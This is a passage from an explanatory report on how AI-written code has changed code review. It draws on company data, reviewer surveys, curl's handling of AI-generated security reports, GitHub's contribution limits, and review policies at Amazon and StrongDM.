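He and colleagues describe the company's merge and revert rates as stable, but the share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that went unmerged grew about fivefold, and somebody may have spent time on each one before the team dropped it. A stable merge rate is also weak evidence of quality here, because software was approving more of the company's code.

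Reverts, which undo merged changes, are more informative because they can reveal problems that reviewers missed. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. It should have risen sharply if lighter reviewing had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, so the fall is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Even if the share of changes that need reverting stays the same, the number of reverts grows as developers make more changes. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 changes lead to 10 reverts and 3,100 lead to 31, and each faulty change takes time to find and undo. At the company, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times what they would have been without AI, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times.

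The figures also don't link each revert to the change it undid, so they can't show whether AI-written changes were the ones that failed. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead, especially when others have already built on the faulty code. Changes that make a program hard to understand may never be reverted, though everyone who works on it later will need more time.

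The researchers also tried to measure repairs. Within a week after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in that project than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so developers seem to have been busier in general. The test doesn't show whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and it leaves out fixes made by colleagues or more than two weeks later.

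### AI-written C++ at Google

Google's records show some drawbacks that are not visible in reverts. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, used 3.52 million changes, across all programming languages, that developers submitted at Google between April 2025 and April 2026. The comparison of code quality uses about 350,000 changes and covers only C++, a language common in programs that must run fast.

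Google's tools record whether a person or an AI produced each piece of text as it enters the file. This avoids the usual problem of AI-assisted code being recorded under a human name. Over the year, AI's share of new code in the company's main programming languages rose from 29% to 69%.

| Outcome for C++ changes | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block submission until resolved | 1.92 times |
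| Comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

By the end of the period, AI had written most of the code in about 60% of C++ changes. If those changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones, reviewers were writing about 23% more comments per change overall than on human-written changes alone.

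The ratios in the table don't adjust for size, and the AI-generated changes were much larger. Their median was 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones, and more of the code was new. Comments rose less than size did, so AI-generated code probably received fewer comments per line. AI caused the extra reviewing if it wrote 89 lines where a person would have written 33, but if developers gave it the bigger jobs, much of that reviewing would have been needed anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the task or the author's experience could also affect the comparison.

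Automatic checks found 23% more inefficiencies per line in AI-generated C++ and 8% more maintainability problems, but 6% fewer correctness and safety problems. Nearly all the warnings in the largest group of maintainability problems concerned header files, which declare what one part of a program contains so that other parts can use it. Since automatic checks already find these problems, an agent could fix them before requesting a review.

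The inefficiencies persisted in live products. Over the year, processor use by functions written largely by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written largely by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI-written functions and 1.25 times for the others. Such differences would be expensive for a company of Google's size, but they are unlikely to make anyone revert a change, and the AI-generated changes had the lower revert rate.

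Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review, or its number of rounds, and whether inefficient code survived it. They conclude that reviewers struggle to catch these faults however thoroughly they review. But difficult changes may both get longer reviews and contain more inefficiencies, which would hide some benefit of careful reading.

The researchers then tried to prevent the faults when the code was written. They had a coding agent rewrite 50 C++ functions, first with ordinary instructions and then with advice on the inefficiencies common in AI-generated code. With the advice, the average number of warnings per function fell from 1.26 to 1.12, and the functions ran more efficiently. The drop was modest, and the test was small and used functions chosen because they had such faults, but the improvement required no extra work from a reviewer.

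## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Company records show that reviews became longer and slower after AI arrived, but they contain little information about why, or what reviewing is like. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 people at a large multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there. The interviewees were mostly senior developers, chosen because they do a lot of reviewing. The survey went to a random sample of recent reviewers, and about 9% answered.

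Keeping up with reviews was difficult for 62% of respondents and not for 18%. Compared with the time before authors used AI to write code, 56% found it harder and 22% found it easier. Smaller groups of roughly 240 to 320 people answered more detailed questions about what had changed:

| What reviewers encountered | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
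| Authors who couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% |
| Code that looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Responses that didn't address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
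| Descriptions without the necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Problems that reviewers see more often aren't always frequent. Only 24% of respondents said that authors were unable to explain their changes at least half the time, though 47% said that changes were too large at least half the time. One interviewee said that when they asked authors why they had written something a certain way, the answer was "AI just did this and I left it like that."

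Review also seems to have become more tiring. It left 56% of respondents feeling more drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% had less patience and focus for it.

### Problems that did not get worse

The survey shows no sign of a general decline in the quality of submissions. Equal shares of reviewers reported seeing untested code more often and less often. The small rise in problems that authors should have caught could be real or due to chance, because with 291 answers the gap between reviewers who answered "more" and those who answered "less" might be anywhere from about −2 to 16 percentage points.

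Some interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions of pull requests leave out the reason for the change, but one suggested that more pull requests now have a proper description. Even if descriptions have improved, an author may be unable to explain the code if an AI wrote both the code and the description. The reviewer then has more to read and can't get an explanation from the author.

Interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored comments, but survey respondents said that both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with a heavy review load may see these problems more often. Some interviewees also worked on old code, where AI tools tend to miss local conventions. If people with heavy review loads do see more of these problems, the survey averages understate the burden on the few people who do most of the reviewing.

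Respondents also did not report a clear rise in changes merged without their review. In the public projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. But for about 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

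### Faster reviews without a lighter load

Most survey respondents liked using AI to review. 68% said it made reviewing faster, 11% said it made reviewing slower, and 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews. But heavier AI use was not associated with less difficulty keeping up on any of four measures of use. People who had used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who had not.

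Newman and colleagues think a heavy review load probably leads people to use AI, rather than AI use adding to the load. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose one reviewer gets 30 changes a week and another gets 10, and each change takes half an hour to review. The busier one starts using AI, which cuts the time per change to 20 minutes and the weekly total from 15 hours to 10. The other spends five hours without AI. In a survey, the AI user would report the heavier load, even though AI saves that person five hours a week.

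A reviewer can also get faster and still fall behind if the number of changes grows by more than AI speeds up each review. The researchers couldn't check whether the people who sped up had an easier load, because the questions about speed and load went to different respondents. People who don't use AI for review are a minority (18%) and may differ from the others in many ways.

Some of the reported speed may come from reading less. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 23% had let AI post comments they hadn't checked. Respondents may also have misjudged their speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

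### Deciding how closely to read

Interviewees said they used to decide how carefully to review a change partly by the author's seniority, expertise and record of good work. That is harder when they don't know how much of the code the author wrote or even read. One said every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

This alone could add hours of work. Suppose a reviewer gets ten changes a week and spends 15 minutes on each of the six from trusted authors and 45 minutes on each of the other four, for a total of 4.5 hours. If all ten now need 45 minutes, the total rises to 7.5 hours, even with no increase in the amount of code submitted. Experienced authors also wait longer for approval.

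The look of the code used to be another cue, since careless work often looked careless. In LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), the engineer Pete Hodgson says that bugs in AI-written code are harder to find because everything looks so thorough. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of developers' online discussions, quotes a reviewer who claims to recognise AI-written code within five minutes. But a reviewer who knows that AI wrote the code still can't tell whether the author checked it, and another developer described feeling like the first human ever to look at the code.

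People can also fake signs of human effort. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes an office worker who edits AI-written reports to sound more personal, and may add a grammatical error, so that colleagues will know a human was involved.

Code authors could tell reviewers how they used AI, and some interviewees said this would help them know what to look for. One checks the logic of every condition in human-written code. Another, on learning that AI wrote the whole change, also asks whether it is the right change to make. Others found such labels useless in practice, or thought it too hard to say how far a change was "AI-authored". Authors also have a reason not to disclose their AI use. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite research in which people who did so lost their colleagues' trust and seemed less competent.

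### Less mentoring

Review has also become less of a chance to teach. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One software architect felt like a "pass through" whose comments went straight back to the author's language model. Half the respondents agreed that review had become less useful for learning detailed programming techniques, while 28% disagreed.

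Reviewers who teach less could save time now but spend more later. If a reviewer explains a mistake and the author remembers, the next change needs fewer comments. An author who pastes the comment into an agent may get the code fixed without learning anything, and the agent may make the same mistake next time. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. The survey isn't evidence that this is typical, since 32% of respondents reported seeing repeated mistakes less often and 24% reported seeing them more often.

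Teams can also teach the AI what they expect. More than half of those asked had added their team's expectations to reusable instructions for AI review, or had seen others do so, and one interviewee's team wanted authors to use the same instructions when writing code. Such instructions pass a lesson on to every author who uses them, but they may not help those authors become good reviewers.

Companies where few people know a part of the code have the most to lose if juniors stop learning it. The survey provides little evidence about this danger. On mentoring, reviewers reported how their exchanges felt, not how much authors had learned, and only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI tools arrived. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their own understanding of the code.

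### The remedies reviewers prefer

The survey asked which changes in working practice had helped most. These are some of the answers:

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
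| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before the author requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

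The top two remedies both require more work from the author. So does the AI remedy that respondents valued most, which is for authors to run an AI review before asking a person to look. Newman and colleagues estimate a 29% chance that a respondent would rank this first among the 14 AI remedies, compared with 20% for having several AI agents review a change or one agent review it repeatedly.

Checking code before submitting it can save the reviewer more time than it takes the author, but authors may skip this step. One engineering manager asks the team to run an AI review before submitting, then runs the same review to see whether they did.

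The ranking favours common remedies, because people are unlikely to pick something they have never seen. Only 10% of respondents put training in their top two, but only 12% had seen it in use. If everyone who chose it was among that 12%, about four in five of those who had seen training chose it, compared with about two thirds for authors' self-review. Training may therefore deserve more attention than its rank suggests, though teams that arrange it may also take review more seriously in general.

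Respondents rated several habits for managing their own attention about equally: focusing on the most important parts of a change, setting aside more time for review, and limiting themselves to a smaller part of the code. Reviewing more selectively saves time only by leaving some code unread, so it could also let more faults through. All these rankings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues caution that they don't show whether the remedies work.

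### Surveys across many companies

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for software engineers and their managers, released two surveys on the subject in 2026. It partnered on the first with Harness, a company that sells tools for releasing software. LeadDev reported that 29% of respondents to that survey said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they took less time and 47% saw no change.

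The published accounts of this survey differ slightly. Carey (2026), in *The State of AI-Driven Software Releases 2026*, reports a sample of more than 400 engineers, while Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) describes 500 engineering leaders. Harness also says the 29% were "spending more time on code review than before", which could mean more hours in total, even if each review took no longer.

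According to Harness' *AI Is Writing More Code Than Ever* (2026), 57% of the organisations surveyed required a person to review every line of AI-written code, and 38% of that group were spending more time on review. If that 38% and the 29% for all organisations come from the same question, only about 17% of the organisations without the rule were spending more time. The rule may add to review time, but companies with riskier software may also be more likely to adopt it.

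CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the second survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports results from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 68% said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

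| Survey | What respondents compared | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues | Keeping up with reviews, before and after AI authoring | 56% | 22% |
| LeadDev with Harness | Effect of AI on time spent reviewing | 29% | 24% |
| LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit | Speed of review cycles since adopting AI | 38% | 25% |

In all three surveys, more people saw things get worse than better, but the five-point gap in the survey with Harness could be chance. The two LeadDev surveys used different questions and samples, so the differences between their results don't establish that review slowed further during 2026. Harness and CodeRabbit both sell products that promise to relieve a bottleneck after the code is written, so they benefit from results that show one.

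Many respondents saw no change or an improvement, so AI doesn't seem to affect every team in the same way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which draws on blogs, articles and Reddit discussions, proposes that whether AI helps or harms review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. Early adopters and vendors write a disproportionate share of such material, so this theory still needs testing.

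### From opinions to hours

These results can't be converted into hours of work. Someone who reviews for two hours every afternoon may find it harder to keep up when submissions rise from four a day to five, yet still spend two hours. A reviewer who loses ten minutes a week can also give the same answer, "more difficult", as one who loses five hours.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% of respondents had coped with the volume by setting aside more time for review, which is the survey's closest evidence on hours. Reviewing interfered with other work more often than before for 32% and less often for 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey recorded weekly review time in broad bands, such as six to ten hours, so someone whose load had grown from six hours to nine would still choose the same band.

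Survey questions about AI-written code are even harder to interpret. Kerner cites a survey by the software company BairesDev in which 67% of developers reported spending more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. But there was also more of that code to review, and the same developers may have spent less time reviewing code written by people.

Low response rates add another uncertainty. People who are fed up with reviewing may be more likely to answer a survey about it, or they may be too busy to do so. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up. If the share was half that, 28%, among the people who didn't respond, the true figure would be about 31%. The answers also don't account for any time that AI saved respondents in their own programming, so they can't show whether reviewers gained or lost time overall.

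### Poor AI work in other offices

Outside software, a 2025 survey did ask workers to estimate the time they lost to "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with.

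BetterUp put the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. BetterUp calls this figure a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. But it also leaves out any time AI saved, so it can't show a net loss. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a similar survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received workslop, and those workers estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. Averaged over all desk workers, that is about 18 minutes a week, which AI could easily save someone who uses it regularly.

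The estimates also depend on recipients correctly recognising AI-generated work and remembering how long they spent on it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that bad memos and slides existed before AI. The reported results don't show how much time people lost to them then. The number of people who send workslop is also uncertain. Axios reports that 18% of AI users admitted to sending unhelpful or low-quality AI-generated content, while BetterUp says that 53% of employees admit to sending workslop at least some of the time.

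Sending workslop damages the sender's reputation, which should discourage some people from doing it. About half the respondents thought less of a sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and 32% didn't want to work with that person again. Nolan (2025) reports in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, so the burden doesn't fall mainly on bosses. Of the respondents, 18% had received it from people who reported to them, and 16% from managers or others above them.

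## Projects and companies that changed their review rules

When checking other people's AI-written work takes too much time, a project or company can refuse some of the work or change who has to check it. Several have done so publicly. We know of these cases because someone wrote about them, often after something had gone wrong, so they show how such rules work but not how common they are.

### curl and the end of its bug bounty

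curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws through a platform called HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded the project and still leads it, wrote that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, and Stenberg largely blamed "AI slop", meaning plausible AI-generated reports with nothing behind them.

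The security team still had to disprove each false report. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. On 31 January 2026, curl ended the bounty. Stenberg had also considered charging a fee for each report, which would have made reporters pay towards the checking. He rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

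Ending curl's bounty removed the reward for careless reports, but careful researchers lost their pay too. Far fewer reports arrived in February, though it isn't clear why, because curl had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the number of reports soon rose above its old level.

### Better reports and longer hours

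The new reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) found in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but about 15% or 16% again described real vulnerabilities. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". An informal poll by Stenberg supports that explanation, because maintainers of Firefox, Django, the Linux kernel and many other projects had seen the same trend, which a new policy at curl couldn't have caused.

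Better reports meant more work for the maintainers. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team would have at most about nine real vulnerabilities a year if it got one report every two days and confirmed under 5%, but about 55 if it got one a day and confirmed 15%. It can close a false report once someone disproves it, but for a real one it also has to write a patch, find out when the fault first appeared and publish an advisory for users. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks and most late evenings, was working more than ever and spending almost every day on security reports.

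AI also helped curl. Over eight to ten months, AI scans of the code led to 200 to 300 fixes. AI-written reports often include a program that reproduces the fault, and such programs used to be hard to produce. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which curl fixed in October. The extra hours made curl safer, but its users got most of the benefit.

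### A month without reports, then reports in public

In July 2026 the maintainers refused vulnerability reports from everyone except customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) described immediate relief, and the team had time to review waiting pull requests and work on neglected code. The pause moved part of the burden to users, who had to wait longer for fixes to any flaws found that month. Stenberg thought some worried companies might buy support contracts, but none did.

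Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. Newcomers benefit because anyone can now comment on a report or help fix the vulnerability. Users face some extra risk, since attackers can read about a vulnerability before curl releases the fix.

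In early November, soon after the new process began, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's scanner, which it had signed up for. Stenberg posted them over several days so the team wouldn't get them all at once. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. About 91% of the reports identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in spring, because curl had since become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

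### Limits on outsiders' pull requests

curl's trouble was with security reports, and in January Stenberg had not yet seen a similar flood of poor pull requests there. Other projects had problems with contributions more generally. According to *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, AI-generated contributions drained maintainers' time at Log4j 2, a logging component for Java programs, and at the game engine Godot. IT Brief New Zealand repeats a complaint from GitHub's discussions with maintainers, one of whom asked how much time they should give to something its author had spent no time on.

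In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers several ways to keep such work out. Its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced the first two in the table, and its *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced the third. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) describes the last.

| Setting | Introduced | Effect on newcomers |
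|---|---|---|
| Turn off pull requests | February | They can't propose changes by pull request |
| Allow pull requests only from collaborators | February | They need a maintainer to give them access first |
| Limit each outsider's open pull requests | June | They must wait for a decision, or withdraw one change to submit another |
| Allow only people with write access to open issues | June | They can't report a bug in the project's issue tracker |

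The limit on open pull requests is the mildest of these rules, and its effect depends on how fast the maintainers work. If an outsider may have two open at once and each stays open for ten days, they can submit one every five days on average. If reviewers fall behind and each stays open for 20 days, the outsider can submit only one every ten days. This protects overloaded reviewers, but newcomers must wait longer to submit more work. The limit also does little against a crowd, since a hundred strangers with one pull request each would stay within it.

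None of these settings distinguishes good code from bad, or AI-written code from human code. A careful newcomer faces the same restriction as someone submitting unread AI output. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors from the limit, but newcomers usually earn that trust by submitting good changes. If a project accepts pull requests only from collaborators, newcomers also lose feedback from reviewers. The project may later run short of reviewers, because it recruits them from its contributors.

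*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) proposes asking contributors for evidence that they have checked their code. A form would ask which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the change. Every contributor would have to provide this evidence, so the rule wouldn't depend on people admitting to AI use, an approach that failed at curl. Software could do some of the checking, for example by running a contributor's new test on the old code, where it should fail if it detects the bug.

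This scheme would leave the project open to strangers but give them more work before anyone looks at their code. First-time contributors might also have to explain their changes in a walkthrough, which would also take a reviewer's time. Baltes and colleagues haven't tested the scheme, and they ask projects that adopt it to measure review effort and defects before and after.

### Senior approval at Amazon

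Companies can restrict who approves their junior engineers' work, even though they can't treat those engineers as strangers. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done this after its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents".

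The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. As reported, the rule did not cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes or code written without AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already reviewed code, so only the special approval for AI-assisted work was new.

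Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the meeting, and the reference to AI had been removed from the later one. The reporting is good evidence that Amazon's managers considered AI a possible cause, but it doesn't establish whether the approval rule ever took effect. If Amazon's account of the incident is right, requiring approval for code changes might not have prevented it.

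AI may also not have been the main reason for the rise in incidents. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* repeats an earlier report in which several Amazon engineers said job cuts had led to more urgent problems each day. If they were right, requiring the remaining senior engineers to review more changes could make the staff shortage worse.

One of the engineers interviewed for the study of Jellyfish's customers described a similar rule at an employer other than Amazon. Such a rule could greatly increase the amount of reviewing senior engineers do. Suppose a team has four senior engineers and twelve others, and each person submits four changes a week. If everyone shares the reviewing equally, each person reviews four changes a week. If 70% of the changes by the twelve others involve AI, and only senior engineers may approve those, each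 senior engineer has to review about 8.4 a week. The others can divide up the rest, about 2.5 each.

The senior engineers' review load more than doubles, although nobody has written more code. The other engineers get less practice at reviewing, which they will need to become senior reviewers themselves. They also wait longer for approval whenever they admit to using AI, and could avoid the delay by not mentioning it. A company that records AI use automatically, as Google does, would depend less on its engineers' honesty.

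### No human review at StrongDM

By contrast, StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' computer systems, barred the people on one of its teams from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, sets out the rules. People on the team describe what the software should do, and agents write and test it until it meets the description. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, confirmed that nobody on the team looks at the agents' code.

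The team's main reason is that AI models had become good enough for this. A summary on the developer news site daily.dev traces the idea to an October 2024 update of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, after which long stretches of AI coding tended to improve a program instead of accumulating errors. Instead of code review, the team uses "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do from start to finish. AI models judge how well the software satisfies them. The team also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, so agents can test against them as often as needed.

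Checking code at StrongDM therefore still takes computing power and the time people spend writing scenarios. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Over 21 working days that is $21,000 a month, about 25 times what the company with the doubling target was spending on Claude Code per developer in April 2026. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would buy ten hours of a human reviewer's time each day, though the AI spending pays for writing the code as well as checking it.

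Tests can catch faults that a tired reviewer would miss, and agents can run thousands of them, but tests catch only what someone thought to test. Baltes and colleagues warn that AI-generated tests can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the code they check, so they pass even though the code is wrong. The risk is smaller if people write the test scenarios and anticipate how the software might fail. A person reading the code may notice a danger that no scenario covers, such as a password saved where anyone could find it.

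The other argument for human review concerns responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulations aren't ready for it. A pull request normally records who approved a change. Without review, a company could still hold whoever wrote the specification responsible, but that person may have described the software correctly and never seen the faulty code. People still review pull requests at curl, whose program is also security-sensitive. The project uses AI review as well, which Stenberg says catches bugs that would otherwise get through.

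### Is reviewers' time a commons?

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, also by Baltes, Cheong and Treude, calls the whole problem a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone, so together they ruin the pasture. In code review, the shared resource is reviewers' time. Suppose ten developers review each other's code, and each can save an hour by submitting a change without checking it, which adds two hours of reviewing in total for their colleagues. If all ten do this, each saves one hour but spends two more reviewing.

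The researchers collected 1,154 posts in September 2025 from 15 sets of discussions on Reddit and Hacker News. An AI model labelled the posts by theme, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234. The most common theme was the pressures that encourage slop, such as employers and websites that reward quantity. It came up in about a quarter of the posts that received a label. One team described in the posts had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, which would take each reviewer two and a half hours a day at half an hour per pull request. Some teams responded by refusing changes of more than 500 lines or by making authors review their own code first.

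The study can't show how many developers share these complaints. The researchers searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", so they found people who already thought the problem was slop and missed most of those who were satisfied. The posts were also written before curl began receiving accurate reports instead of false ones.

That change makes the comparison with a pasture less apt, because an accurate report improves a program that billions of people use, whereas another cow only damages the pasture. curl's difficulty now looks more like that of a public good, which everyone benefits from whether or not they pay. Limiting reports would protect the maintainers' time but leave faults in the program. Stenberg has asked for more money from the companies that use curl, which would let the project hire people to fix those faults. Baltes and colleagues still count the needless length of accurate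 reports as slop, because it adds to the reader's work. Stenberg also finds the reports far too long but rejects the word "slop", since they describe real faults.

The comparison fits a firm even less well, because a firm pays for both the author's hour and the reviewer's two. A manager can require authors to check their code, set aside time for reviewing or reward people who review well, and Hardin's herders had no such manager. When a chief technology officer tells engineers to double their merged pull requests, the extra load on reviewers comes from a decision that the officer can reverse. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that employers add to the problem when they reward the number of pull requests or insist on AI use. They want teams to set their own rules, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that managed shared resources successfully. But they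 also want company leaders to count reviewing in performance evaluations, which a team can't arrange for itself.

A commons can still arise inside a large firm if several departments depend on the same reviewers. Suppose five departments need the two billing engineers in the earlier example to review their changes. Each department's manager has a target for finished features and pays nothing for the engineers' time, so each has a reason to send them as many changes as possible. Someone senior to all five managers could limit the number, but only if they know how many hours the two engineers spend reviewing.
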